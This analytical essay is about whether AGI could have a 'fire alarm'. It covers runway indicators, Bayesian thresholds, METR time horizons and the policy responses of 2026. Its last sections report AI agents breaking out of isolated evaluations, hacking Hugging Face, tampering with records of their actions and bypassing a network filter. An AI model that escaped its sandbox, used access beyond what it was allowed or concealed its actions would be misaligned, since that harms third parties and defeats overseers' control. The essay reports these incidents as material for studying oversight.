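In 1932, when James Chadwick discovered the neutron, none of Levin and Maas's six signals would have pointed to an atomic bomb, and little would have changed over the next six years. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus, and other laboratories repeated the result within weeks. In spring 1939 several groups found that each split released more neutrons, which could split more nuclei. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, estimated that about a kilogram of uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb. By mid-1941 physicists knew several ways to separate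 that isotope and had identified plutonium as a second possible explosive.

Most of the signals would therefore have turned positive within about two and a half years. A government watching them would have had four years' warning of the first bomb, but only months' warning of the full-scale American effort. No signal would have predicted fission itself, the surprise discovery that made surface area grow. An alarm of this kind can only track what happens after such a discovery.

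The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, far more than Frisch and Peierls had estimated. Their estimate was still good enough to show that building a bomb was an industrial task. But it was secret, as was most of the later evidence, so less was made public just as the research became informative.

The atomic bomb program is also an easy test for these signals, because Levin and Maas modeled their idea of a runway on it. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which they treat as a false alarm, is a harder test. The table scores both programs in hindsight.

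| Signal | Bomb research, mid-1941 | Strategic Computing, mid-1980s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known sub-problems | Yes: produce enough uranium-235 or plutonium, then assemble it quickly | Yes, on paper: a plan with dated goals for vision, speech, reasoning and hardware |
| Production function | Rough estimates of the material and plants required | None: nobody knew how much intelligence a faster machine would yield |
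| Capital intensiveness | High: reactors and separation plants | Partial: money bought hardware but not the missing methods |
| Parallelism | Several separation methods, plus plutonium | Several computer designs and military applications |
| Feedback speed | Quick in the laboratory, slow for the plants | Quick demonstrations, which were poor guides to harder conditions |
| Behavior | Physicists had stopped publishing | Japan had started a national project, and the United States was responding |

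A rule that sounded the alarm at four positive signals out of six would probably have sounded for both the bomb project and DARPA's program. DARPA had a roadmap, but it was wrong about what the listed components would achieve together. The clearest difference is that only the bomb researchers could estimate their production function. AI research in 2026 falls somewhere between the two, since scaling laws relate compute to a model's errors but nobody knows what level of error corresponds to AGI.

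Strategic Computing is better evidence of misjudgment than of what a crash program can achieve. It spent $100 million a year, which was about 0.003 percent of American GDP in 1983 and less than a hundredth of the Manhattan Project's peak share. That was too little to show what a real crash program would have achieved.

### What became of the 2020 evidence

In 2020, Levin and Maas judged that the runway most likely still lay ahead. Most of the evidence they gave for this has since changed.

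| Evidence in 2020 | Situation in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Almost no leading laboratory claimed a full plan for AGI, and OpenAI avoided strong claims about scaling | Altman says OpenAI knows how to build AGI, but outsiders still have no plan they can check |
| No AI laboratory had secured multibillion-dollar annual funding; Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI over several years | Anthropic's costs run at close to $40 billion a year |
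| Five technology companies with research budgets above $10 billion were not betting heavily on AGI | Four technology companies plan more than $700 billion of capital spending this year, mostly to serve customers |
| The United States and China showed little fear of being surprised by AGI | The White House describes a race for "Super Intelligence"; China's policy still looks mainly industrial |
| No credible voices suspected a secret state sprint | No sprint is known, and rumors are now too common to mean much |
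| Researchers had not solved, or in many cases even formulated, the key questions | Researchers still disagree about whether essential ideas are missing |

Levin and Maas reasoned that if anyone could make a convincing case that AGI was within sprinting distance, rich companies would be investing far more. Companies now are investing far more, so by that reasoning investment has changed from evidence against AGI being that close to evidence for it. But commercial demand explains so much of the spending that it is safer to treat it as neutral.

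Almost all of these items concern behavior. Levin and Maas proposed five technical signals but hardly used them in their assessment, presumably because nobody had measured them. The assessment could therefore have missed an open runway if every laboratory and government had also overlooked it, because their behavior would have looked the same.

Nobody knows yet whether the 2020 reading was correct. If scaling alone turns out to be enough for AGI, the reading was wrong, and the behavioral signals failed to show an open runway for several years.

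### Yudkowsky's case against reading the signs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2017 that nothing short of a working AGI would clearly show that AGI was near. He noted that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he ran the first one.

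People also said flight was fifty years away when it really was. Yudkowsky argues that a researcher who can't see how to do something feels much the same whether the solution is two years away or fifty, so the forecast is little help in judging how long it will take.

Most observers know less than Wright or Fermi did. The date of an invention depends on what the best-informed group knows, and the typical expert knows less than that. In December 1942, a physicist outside the project could believe that nuclear energy was decades away while Fermi's reactor was already running in Chicago. Experts also tend to judge how far off an invention is by how hard their work is with present tools, which may improve quickly. Yudkowsky roughly estimated that one graduate student could do in a week whatever the whole field of neural networks could do five years before.

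He thinks milestones don't solve the problem, since machines often reach them because the tasks were easier than people expected. Some people once thought a computer would need something close to general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997, they mostly learned that chess was easier than they had believed. The first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people overestimated most.

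A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. An analyst thinks a task is equally likely to require general intelligence or not. She gives a 5 percent chance that someone will solve it this year if it does, and a 40 percent chance if it doesn't. When someone solves it, the probability that it required general intelligence drops from 50 percent to 11 percent, so reaching the milestone gives her good reason to doubt that it indicates general intelligence.

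Surveys offer little help. Yudkowsky cites one in which researchers gave a median forecast of 44 years when asked about machines doing every task better than people, and 121 years when asked about automating every occupation. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast for outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years closer between two surveys held a year apart. They also cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past failed predictions.

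The historical examples are less damaging than they appear. Yudkowsky chose two famous misjudgments, but Leo Szilard, who had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, was far less dismissive than Fermi. Wright made his remark after a disappointing season of gliding. By the following autumn, the brothers had tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel and made hundreds of controlled flights in a new glider, and most of the remaining work was on an engine and propellers. Asking Wright in late 1902 what was left to do would have revealed much more than asking him for a date. But only someone with access to the Wrights could have asked, so the objection about peak knowledge still stands.

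Yudkowsky allows that people can sometimes see a year or two ahead, though even that is hard. He once asked a panel of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two answers. They were a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them, and a score of 80 to 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The Winograd prediction was correct, but anyone relying on it would have had almost no time to prepare once the two years ran out. The best published scores were still below 80 percent at that point, in late 2018, and they reached about 90 percent during 2019.

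### What short-range indicators have predicted

METR's time horizon has the longest record of any current indicator. An analyst in early 2024 who started from Claude Opus 3's time horizon of four minutes and assumed the older doubling time of seven months would have predicted about 43 minutes two years later. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, so the forecast would have been right about the direction but too low by a factor of about 17.

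METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

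The same trend has been a poor guide to work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds a similar gap inside companies. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The OpenAI data cover only four months, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic. Still, this evidence deserves more weight than another benchmark score because an alarm should track real work.

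Forecasters have also underestimated how much AI progress would speed up. METR researchers spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data. They found that its models' benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* recounts that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

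These are some of the best-informed outsiders in the field, and they underestimated a change that was already happening. Part of the evidence came from models that Anthropic had not released, which illustrates Yudkowsky's point about peak knowledge. Access helped but didn't settle everything, and Infobae reports that METR's understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

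The checklist in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* allows a fairer test, because it dates from around the start of 2025. A fast path to AGI would bring major progress on many of the checklist's indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. So far the results are mixed. Spending on data centers has kept rising steeply, and models can handle much longer tasks. The fast path also requires their reasoning to carry over to questions without clear answers, but it has not carried over well. Finally, the path requires yearly breakthroughs, and people could argue indefinitely about whether those have happened.

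One item on the checklist, AI that doubles the speed of AI researchers, does not distinguish between the scenarios, because it also occurs in the essay's slow path, which reaches 2035 without AGI. The relevant indicator is whether the speedup keeps growing.

### Saturated and gamed benchmarks

A benchmark stops being useful once the best models all score near the top. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects that its designers meant to be difficult. GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020, against about 90 percent for human experts. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, and later models' scores are so close together that the test barely distinguishes them. Leading benchmarks now often reach this point within two years. An early warning system that depended on one would then stop detecting progress while AI was still improving.

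Models can also score well for reasons other than ability, such as when test questions leak into their training data. When researchers removed one answer option from MMLU questions, GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57 percent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test. Companies influence results too. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a model's score. Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model in a public ranking. If a government attached consequences to a high score, companies would also have a reason to lower it.

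All-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model earns credit only if it gets all of them right. A model that is right 80 percent of the time at each step passes 11 percent of such tasks, and one that is right 95 percent of the time passes 60 percent. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which apparent jumps of this kind disappeared under finer scoring. Evaluators should therefore record partial progress, especially near a threshold.

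Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that add new questions every month, tests that a computer generates as the model takes them, and private question sets under strict access controls. But scores from different versions of a test are not directly comparable, so evaluators would need to run the same models on the old and new versions to tell whether a change in scores reflects a change in AI or only in the test.

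### From signals to a probability

Even after a good signal goes off, the probability of a runway can remain fairly low. Suppose an analyst initially puts that probability at 10 percent, and her signal goes off 80 percent of the time when the runway is open and 20 percent of the time when it isn't. These numbers, and the others in this part of the analysis, are illustrative.

In 100 situations like hers, the runway would be open in 10, and the signal would sound in 8 of those. It would be closed in the other 90, and the signal would sound in 18 of those. Of the 26 alarms, 8 would be correct, so the probability that the runway is open after one alarm is 8/26, or 31 percent.

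Several signals are easier to combine using odds. A 10 percent probability is odds of 1 to 9. If the signals' errors are independent, each alarm multiplies the odds by 80/20, or 4, and each signal that does not go off multiplies them by 20/80, or 1/4.

| Readings | Probability that the runway is open |
| --- | --- |
| One signal, silent | 2.7% |
| One alarm and one silent signal | 10% |
| One alarm | 31% |
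| Two independent alarms | 64% |
| Three independent alarms | 88% |

This provides the rule for conflicting signals that the 2020 paper lacked. Two equally reliable signals that disagree cancel out.

Most of this gain depends on the two signals being independent. If the second signal only repeats the first, the probability stays at 31 percent. If it repeats the first signal half the time and is independent the other half, the probability rises only to 40 percent. Many of the available indicators are not independent, because they share a cause. Time horizons and capability indexes, for example, both depend heavily on tasks that a computer can check, so progress confined to such tasks would raise both. Either would be better paired with an indicator that has different weaknesses, such as the survey asking research managers what they could do with ten times the resources.

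Reducing false alarms usually helps more than catching every real case. A perfect hit rate would raise the probability that the runway is open after one alarm from 31 percent to only 36 percent, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 20 to 5 percent would raise it to 64 percent. Frequent checking makes false alarms more of a problem. With independent yearly readings and a 20 percent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is 67 percent if the runway stays closed.

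Nobody knows the indicators' error rates. Two historical cases, the atomic bomb and a failed computing program, are too few to establish a hit rate of 80 percent or a false-alarm rate of 20 percent. Analysts could ask experts to estimate both rates in advance, publish the range, and then test the experts on forecasting events that resolve within a year. Poor short-range forecasts would be a reason to distrust the experts, though good ones wouldn't prove that they could recognize a runway.

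### When a warning justifies action

The right threshold depends on what the government would do. Let C be the cost of an action, L the loss it would avert if the runway is open, and p the probability that it is open. A government that acts pays C for certain. One that doesn't act faces an expected loss of p × L that it could have averted. Acting is better when

p × L > C, or p > C/L

Weather forecasters call this the cost-loss rule. Suppose three actions would each avert a loss of 100 units. A reporting requirement costs 2 units, so its threshold is a probability of 2 percent, and it is worth adopting even without an alarm. An emergency inspection program costs 25 units, so its threshold is 25 percent, which one alarm is enough to reach. A halt to the largest training runs costs 50 units, so it needs a probability above 50 percent, which takes two independent alarms. A warning system should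 therefore have several thresholds, with low-cost actions tied to weak evidence.

The rule also shows when an alarm is useless. In this example, a single signal moves the probability to either 2.7 or 31 percent. If an action's threshold is below 2.7 percent, the government should act whether or not the signal appears. If the threshold is above 31 percent, the signal alone cannot justify the action.

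Two people can accept the same probability and still disagree about what to do. In 1939, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he answered ten percent. Rabi replied that a ten percent chance of dying is not remote.

The rule is less useful when the possible loss is very large. If L is the value of human civilization, C/L is close to zero and the rule would justify almost any precaution. Sarma and colleagues make this objection to the common argument that preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. Part of the answer is to count in L only the loss that a particular action would avert, which may be small even when the danger is great. C should also include the harm the action would do if the alarm is false. For example, a poorly designed regulation could favor large companies or hold back useful research.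 Waiting also has some value if better evidence will arrive soon enough to act on.

### How much time a warning would give

The time horizon allows a rough calculation of lead time. In spring 2026, METR confirmed a horizon of at least 16 hours. If the event to prepare for is a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, reaching it from 16 hours takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings. The November update raised the starting point to roughly 40 hours, which leaves about 2.1 doublings.

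| Doubling time | From 16 to 167 hours | From 40 to 167 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 89 days | 10 months | 6 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 14 months |

These are also illustrations, and they assume a constant doubling time. A model with a one-month horizon on METR's tasks would not necessarily be AGI or prove that the runway is open.

Measurement uses up some of the warning time. On November 5, 2026, METR published its view that models Anthropic had 113 days earlier, on July 15, might have crossed a warning threshold. At the latest pace, that is long enough for the time horizon to double once.

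Legislation usually takes even longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It entered into force 39 months later, and most of its duties were due to apply two years after that. California's law on frontier AI transparency, SB 53, took effect a year after a state senator introduced it in January 2025, but legislators had already spent much of 2024 on a related bill that the governor vetoed. In this example, a doubling time of four months leaves eight months to act, which is too short even for California's schedule. Governments can spend money or issue orders within weeks in an emergency if they already have the legal authority. A legislature that waits for the alarm before granting that authority will probably be too late.

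### RAND's thresholds and Anthropic's

Sarma and colleagues' RAND report suggests two triggers, either of which would require planners to revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines. One is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and the other is the automation of more than 50 percent of AI research.

The software trigger doesn't specify a success rate or the kind of project. If "several weeks" means 80 working hours and a 50 percent success rate is enough, AI could cross the threshold on METR's tasks after one more doubling in task length, around March 2027. If the trigger requires 80 percent success on the messy projects companies have, the threshold could be much further away. A usable version might require an outside evaluator to find 80 percent success in two successive tests on private projects that take people who already know the code 80 hours.

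The 50 percent trigger is even more ambiguous, because it depends on how much AI involvement counts. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, which is well short of the threshold, but more than 90 percent of the work was at a level where AI at least "collaborates", which is far beyond it.

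The share of research that AI leads is also a poor measure of the pace of research. By Amdahl's law, automating 26 percent of the work completely and leaving the rest unchanged would make research at most 35 percent faster. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. If both figures are about right, much of the gain comes from AI helping with work that people still lead, and an alarm that counted only the work AI leads would miss that gain. Such an alarm could also go off when research isn't speeding up, because companies may need more automation just to keep up their present pace, as Sarma and colleagues note.

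The RAND report presents its triggers as examples and gives no calculation for them. Language models drafted most of the report, under human review. That doesn't make the triggers wrong, but a reader can't tell whether someone judged 50 percent to be a meaningful level or whether reviewers just left a round number in place. The report also contains statements that are hard to reconcile. One chapter gives a Google model's score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of novel reasoning, as roughly 85 percent, while a table in the next chapter lists leading models as well below expert level on the same test.

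Elsewhere the report warns against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. It notes that AI has passed professional examinations and saturated difficult benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy. However, no government had promised to act when AI reached those milestones. These cases show that milestones are easy to ignore when nobody has committed to a response, but they provide little evidence about thresholds with a response attached.

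Anthropic's own threshold is a better guide to what goes wrong in practice. The company's public August risk report put its speedup at less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in the confidential version was just under two, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

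The answer depends heavily on which indicator one reads:

| Indicator at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Reading | Above twofold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff's estimates of their own productivity | About 12-fold | Yes |
| Growth of benchmark scores against the rate before October 2025 | 1.9-fold (1.5 to 2.8) | Unclear |
| METR's judgment of progress on well-defined tasks | About 2-fold (1.3 to 3) | Unclear |

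METR treats the staff estimates as very weak evidence. The ranges of the other two readings extend well to either side of the threshold, so no evaluator could say with confidence whether the company is above or below it. The baseline is uncertain too, because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Whoever sets a threshold therefore has to decide beforehand what to do when a range straddles it. Acting when the top of the range passes two would catch nearly every real case but produce many false alarms. Waiting for the bottom to pass two would produce few false alarms but miss many real cases, and at Anthropic it would mean waiting even though progress is probably already twice as fast as before. The cost-loss rule suggests using the top of the range for cheap steps, such as an outside review, and the bottom for expensive ones.

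Someone also has to decide who judges whether the indicators have reached the threshold. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other experts cannot repeat the judgment. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has promised a company report on where Anthropic stands against its own policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Until outsiders can see the evidence, the company will control most of the data that could trigger an alarm, even though it has the most to lose from one.

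## Whether people would act on the alarm

An accurate alarm is useless if everyone who hears it waits for someone else to react. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay is mainly about this problem. He doubted that anyone could forecast AGI, and he argued that people who saw a warning sign would still hesitate to act on it.

### Permission to react

Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works mainly by creating common knowledge. When an alarm rings, there is usually no fire, so it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yet people who would sit and watch the smoke will get up for the alarm. Everyone hears it, knows that everyone else hears it, and so on, so nobody who walks out risks looking foolish.

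Suppose ten officials have each concluded from private evidence that AGI may be close. None knows that the other nine agree, so each expects to look alarmist by speaking first. Even if each learned what the others thought, each might doubt that the others had learned it too. An announcement to all ten in the same room would remove these doubts at once.

Yudkowsky thinks people mistake this fear of embarrassment for uncertainty about the facts, and he suggests a way to tell the two apart. Someone might give AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within a certain number of years and feel that this is too uncertain to act on. She can then imagine a world where everyone shares her estimate and agrees on what to do about it. If acting would feel easy in that world, she was held back by fear of embarrassment rather than uncertainty about the date.

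Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have no fire alarm except a working AGI, because people would be able to dispute every earlier sign. Prominent researchers had said they would be convinced AGI was near only if they saw how to build it with their current tools, stopped finding their own work difficult, or were struck by how intelligent a system seemed. Yudkowsky thought these signs would come too late, and that the researchers' work would never become easy because companies pay their best researchers to do whatever is still hard.

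He also imagined that skeptics in the last years before AGI would object that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and Chan and colleagues report that some research staff at leading companies delegate all their coding to AI. As he predicted, researchers still disagree about how close AGI is.

Yudkowsky also wrote, as a challenge, that nobody had described a specific alarm, argued convincingly for how much time it would leave, and named the projects that should start only once it sounded.

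### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's main evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley (1968), reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They invited male students to an interview about life at an urban university. While the students filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room, the experimenters piped in smoke through a wall vent. They stopped six minutes after someone first noticed the smoke, when it was thick enough to obscure vision.

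| Who was in the room | Trials | Trials in which someone reported the smoke |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One student | 24 | 18 (75%) |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Three students | 8 | 3 (38%) |

The groups of three students are the most informative because none of their members were actors. If each student had behaved like the lone students, all three would have stayed silent in 0.25³, or 1.6 percent, of groups, and someone would have reported the smoke in about 98 percent. The samples are small, but the effect is too large to be due to chance. The 95 percent interval for the share who reported the smoke is 53 to 90 percent for lone students and less than 1 to 45 percent for students sitting with actors.

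The students who stayed said they had decided that the smoke was not from a fire; they did not say they had been embarrassed. Many took it for steam or vapor from the air conditioning, and two suspected a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all denied that the other people had influenced them. Latané and Darley preferred the explanation that each student saw calm faces and inferred that there was no danger. Fear of looking foolish could be one reason the faces were calm, but the experiment did not measure it.

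The original experiment also had no fire alarm, so although it supports Yudkowsky's claim that groups underreact to an ambiguous danger, it can't show that an alarm would have made them act.

A related experiment points to a problem that common knowledge would not solve. Darley and Latané had students listen over an intercom to someone who seemed to be having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before the victim's voice was cut off, compared with 31 percent of those who believed four others were listening. The listeners could not see one another, so they were not influenced by calm faces. Each could assume that someone else had already acted and that any blame for doing nothing would be shared. A public alarm could make this worse, because every ministry that heard it would know that all the others had heard it.

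### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that fire alarms work the way Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even when a smoke alarm rang. In another film, people who heard a fire alarm waited for instructions, and left quickly once a fire warden in a vest told them to go. She also collected a month of tweets about people ignoring alarms, including in an airport and a hospital. Her most serious case is a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester that killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Some customers there had reportedly wanted to finish their meals even though they could see the smoke.

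This evidence shows that people sometimes ignore alarms, but not how often. People are more likely to tweet about an alarm that everyone ignored than about an orderly evacuation. The psychologists who ran the filmed experiment never wrote it up, and Grace is unsure whether the Woolworths alarm rang in time to help. Still, even occasional failures weaken Yudkowsky's explanation, because someone who knows that people sometimes ignore alarms can't be certain, when one rings, that everyone will consider it acceptable to leave.

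Grace suggests several other ways alarms get people out of buildings. They wake people who are asleep, and they make an unbearable noise. They also give a cautious person something to point to besides her own judgment. In schools and dormitories, they work largely because an authority requires everyone to leave. The dean who wrote that rule did so long before any fire, when writing it didn't make the dean look frightened. Grace concludes that institutions should write cautious policies when and where caution isn't embarrassing.

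Grace also questions whether the smoke experiment is about embarrassment. People in groups may have more information, since seeing two others look unworried is a reason to worry less. In that case, the lone students might have been the ones who misjudged the danger, as there was no fire. Or people may dislike doing anything conspicuous. She expects she would also find it hard to leave a room full of people if hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window.

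Another of Grace's explanations is that the first person to leave is making a bid to lead the group, and everyone will see whether the others follow. To separate this from the fear of looking scared, she imagines someone saying, "I'm just going to go outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person." Saying this should make leaving harder if people mainly fear looking scared, but easier if they mainly fear a failed bid to lead, because nobody has to follow. Grace's intuition is that it would be easier, but she has not run the experiment. The answer would affect the design of an AI alarm. Respected scientists could relieve a fear of looking scared by saying that they are worried too, while a joint statement would suit officials who fear that nobody will follow them, because all the signatories would act together.

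Finally, Grace argues that people often come to take a danger seriously without any decisive signal. For example, someone asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another person agrees, and a third gets up to look. Smaller groups of scientists were already worried that chemicals called CFCs were destroying the ozone layer when the American National Academy of Sciences reported strong support for the theory in 1976. Several countries then banned some uses of CFCs. Concern about genetic engineering spread from a few biologists to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on safety rules, although some objected until the end.

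These examples support her against Yudkowsky's picture of people sitting in the smoke until too late. But they are cases in which concern did spread, and it spread slowly. Chemists proposed the ozone theory in 1974, but governments didn't sign the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs, until 1987. A warning based on AI's time horizon might leave only eight months to act.

Gradual persuasion can also stall for trivial reasons, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 with an example much like this one. Of ten officials, one will speak up whatever the others do, another will speak once one person has, another once two have, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. But if the second official is slightly more cautious and also waits for two people, the first speaks and nobody follows, although the other nine officials have the same views as before. An alarm that all ten had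 agreed to follow would still get them all to speak.

### Alarms that people build

Levin and Maas propose that measuring progress toward the runway could provide a "fire alarm" for AGI. They cite Yudkowsky's essay but don't respond to its conclusion that no such alarm will exist.

The two positions are compatible if they concern different kinds of alarm. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against an alarm that occurs naturally, such as an AI achievement so striking that everyone draws the same conclusion from it. Levin and Maas want people to build an alarm. Grace points out that people also built fire alarms, chose how much smoke would set them off, and wrote the rule about leaving the building. She doubts that people would run outside as fast if the ringing came from an equally reliable object they had found in nature.

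A purpose-built alarm can work even when the evidence is open to dispute. Governments can agree that a certain reading will trigger a certain action while that reading still seems far off and agreeing makes nobody look frightened. They will still argue about what the reading means, but they can do so before an emergency.

Yudkowsky would probably reply that governments capable of making such an agreement would already be acting. He believes that institutions that handle a problem badly in many ways at once do not start handling it well when a new sign appears. This is a good argument against postponing cheap precautions. He was writing about alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and can start at any time. But by the cost-loss rule, an expensive measure such as a halt to large training runs may be a mistake when the chance of an open runway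 is 10 percent and justified when it is 60 percent. Preparing the halt now and carrying it out only after a warning is a reasonable answer to his challenge.

Governments can agree on a warning signal and still fail to act on it if they have not agreed on how to respond. On January 30, 2020, the World Health Organization declared the new coronavirus a public health emergency of international concern, the highest alarm available under rules that nearly every country had accepted. Many governments did little until March. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response later called February 2020 a lost month. The rules specified who could declare an emergency and how, but left most of the response to each government.

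### The summer and autumn of 2026

A real warning sign tested these ideas in July 2026. OpenAI had given about 1,200 of its AI agents cybersecurity evaluations that each was supposed to complete in isolation. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board and gained unauthorized access to the internet. They then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to understand how the evaluation would score them.

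The attack was a vivid public sign that developers could lose control of their systems, so it tests whether such a sign gets people to act. It was not a runway signal, because it gave no indication of whether more money would bring AGI sooner.

The AI companies acted first. Thirty-six days after the attack ended, on August 18, OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28. Anthropic had found that its own models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies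 began releasing new models in the first three days of September.

Some employees of the companies also dissented. Employees published an open letter, and Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a warning that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported in September.

On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman promised to match that commitment and that Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need to slow down, although he said Meta had delayed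 one of its models over safety and security concerns.

By September 14, President Trump had rejected guardrails for AI. Axios quoted him as saying that the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Later that month he signed a voluntary accord with AI companies and agreed to talks with China, but neither put a binding limit on AI development.

OpenAI went further after another incident on September 20, when an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. It stopped that training run and announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

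The people who acted were mostly those with the best evidence and direct control of the machines. They took steps they could reverse on their own, and no company publicly accepted a limit that would hold even if a competitor went ahead. The pauses were also partly repairs to a security failure, so they are weak evidence that a company would stop because of a warning about AGI when nothing had visibly gone wrong.

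The events of these months partly support both Yudkowsky and Grace. As Yudkowsky predicted, the sign remained open to dispute, and the president and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, drew opposite conclusions from the same summer. Opinion also shifted without a decisive signal, as Grace predicted, with Altman and Musk speaking up soon after Amodei did.

But embarrassment seems to have stopped being the main obstacle. By mid-September the heads of three leading AI companies had publicly endorsed slowing down, and everyone in the industry knew it. The remaining obstacle was a conflict of interest, which an alarm may not be able to resolve.

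A simple game shows why. Two developers each decide whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 4 points, and if both race, each gets 2. A developer that holds back while the other races gets 0. Let p be the probability that the other developer holds back. If racing alone is worth 3 points, then holding back is better when

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), or p > 2/3

Here a shared alarm can help, because each developer wants to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. But if racing alone is worth 5 points, racing is better at every value of p, so common knowledge doesn't help. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Levin and Maas expect once the runway opens. An alarm could even make matters worse by confirming to both sides that the prize is within reach. The White House seems to see the situation this way, since it talks of a race. Changing its choice would require changing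 the payoffs, for example with inspections that catch a rival who races or penalties that make racing less rewarding.

### Designing a warning that people will follow

Who issues the warning matters a great deal. AI companies and defense agencies are poor choices because both have money at stake in whether AGI seems near. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider placing independent auditors or supervisors inside some AI companies, and cite the American regulators of banks and nuclear plants as models. A panel that drew on such auditors would see more than outsiders do. It would need funding independent of the companies and the government of the day, and the right to publish a warning without anyone's permission. For rival governments to trust it, its members should come from more than one country.

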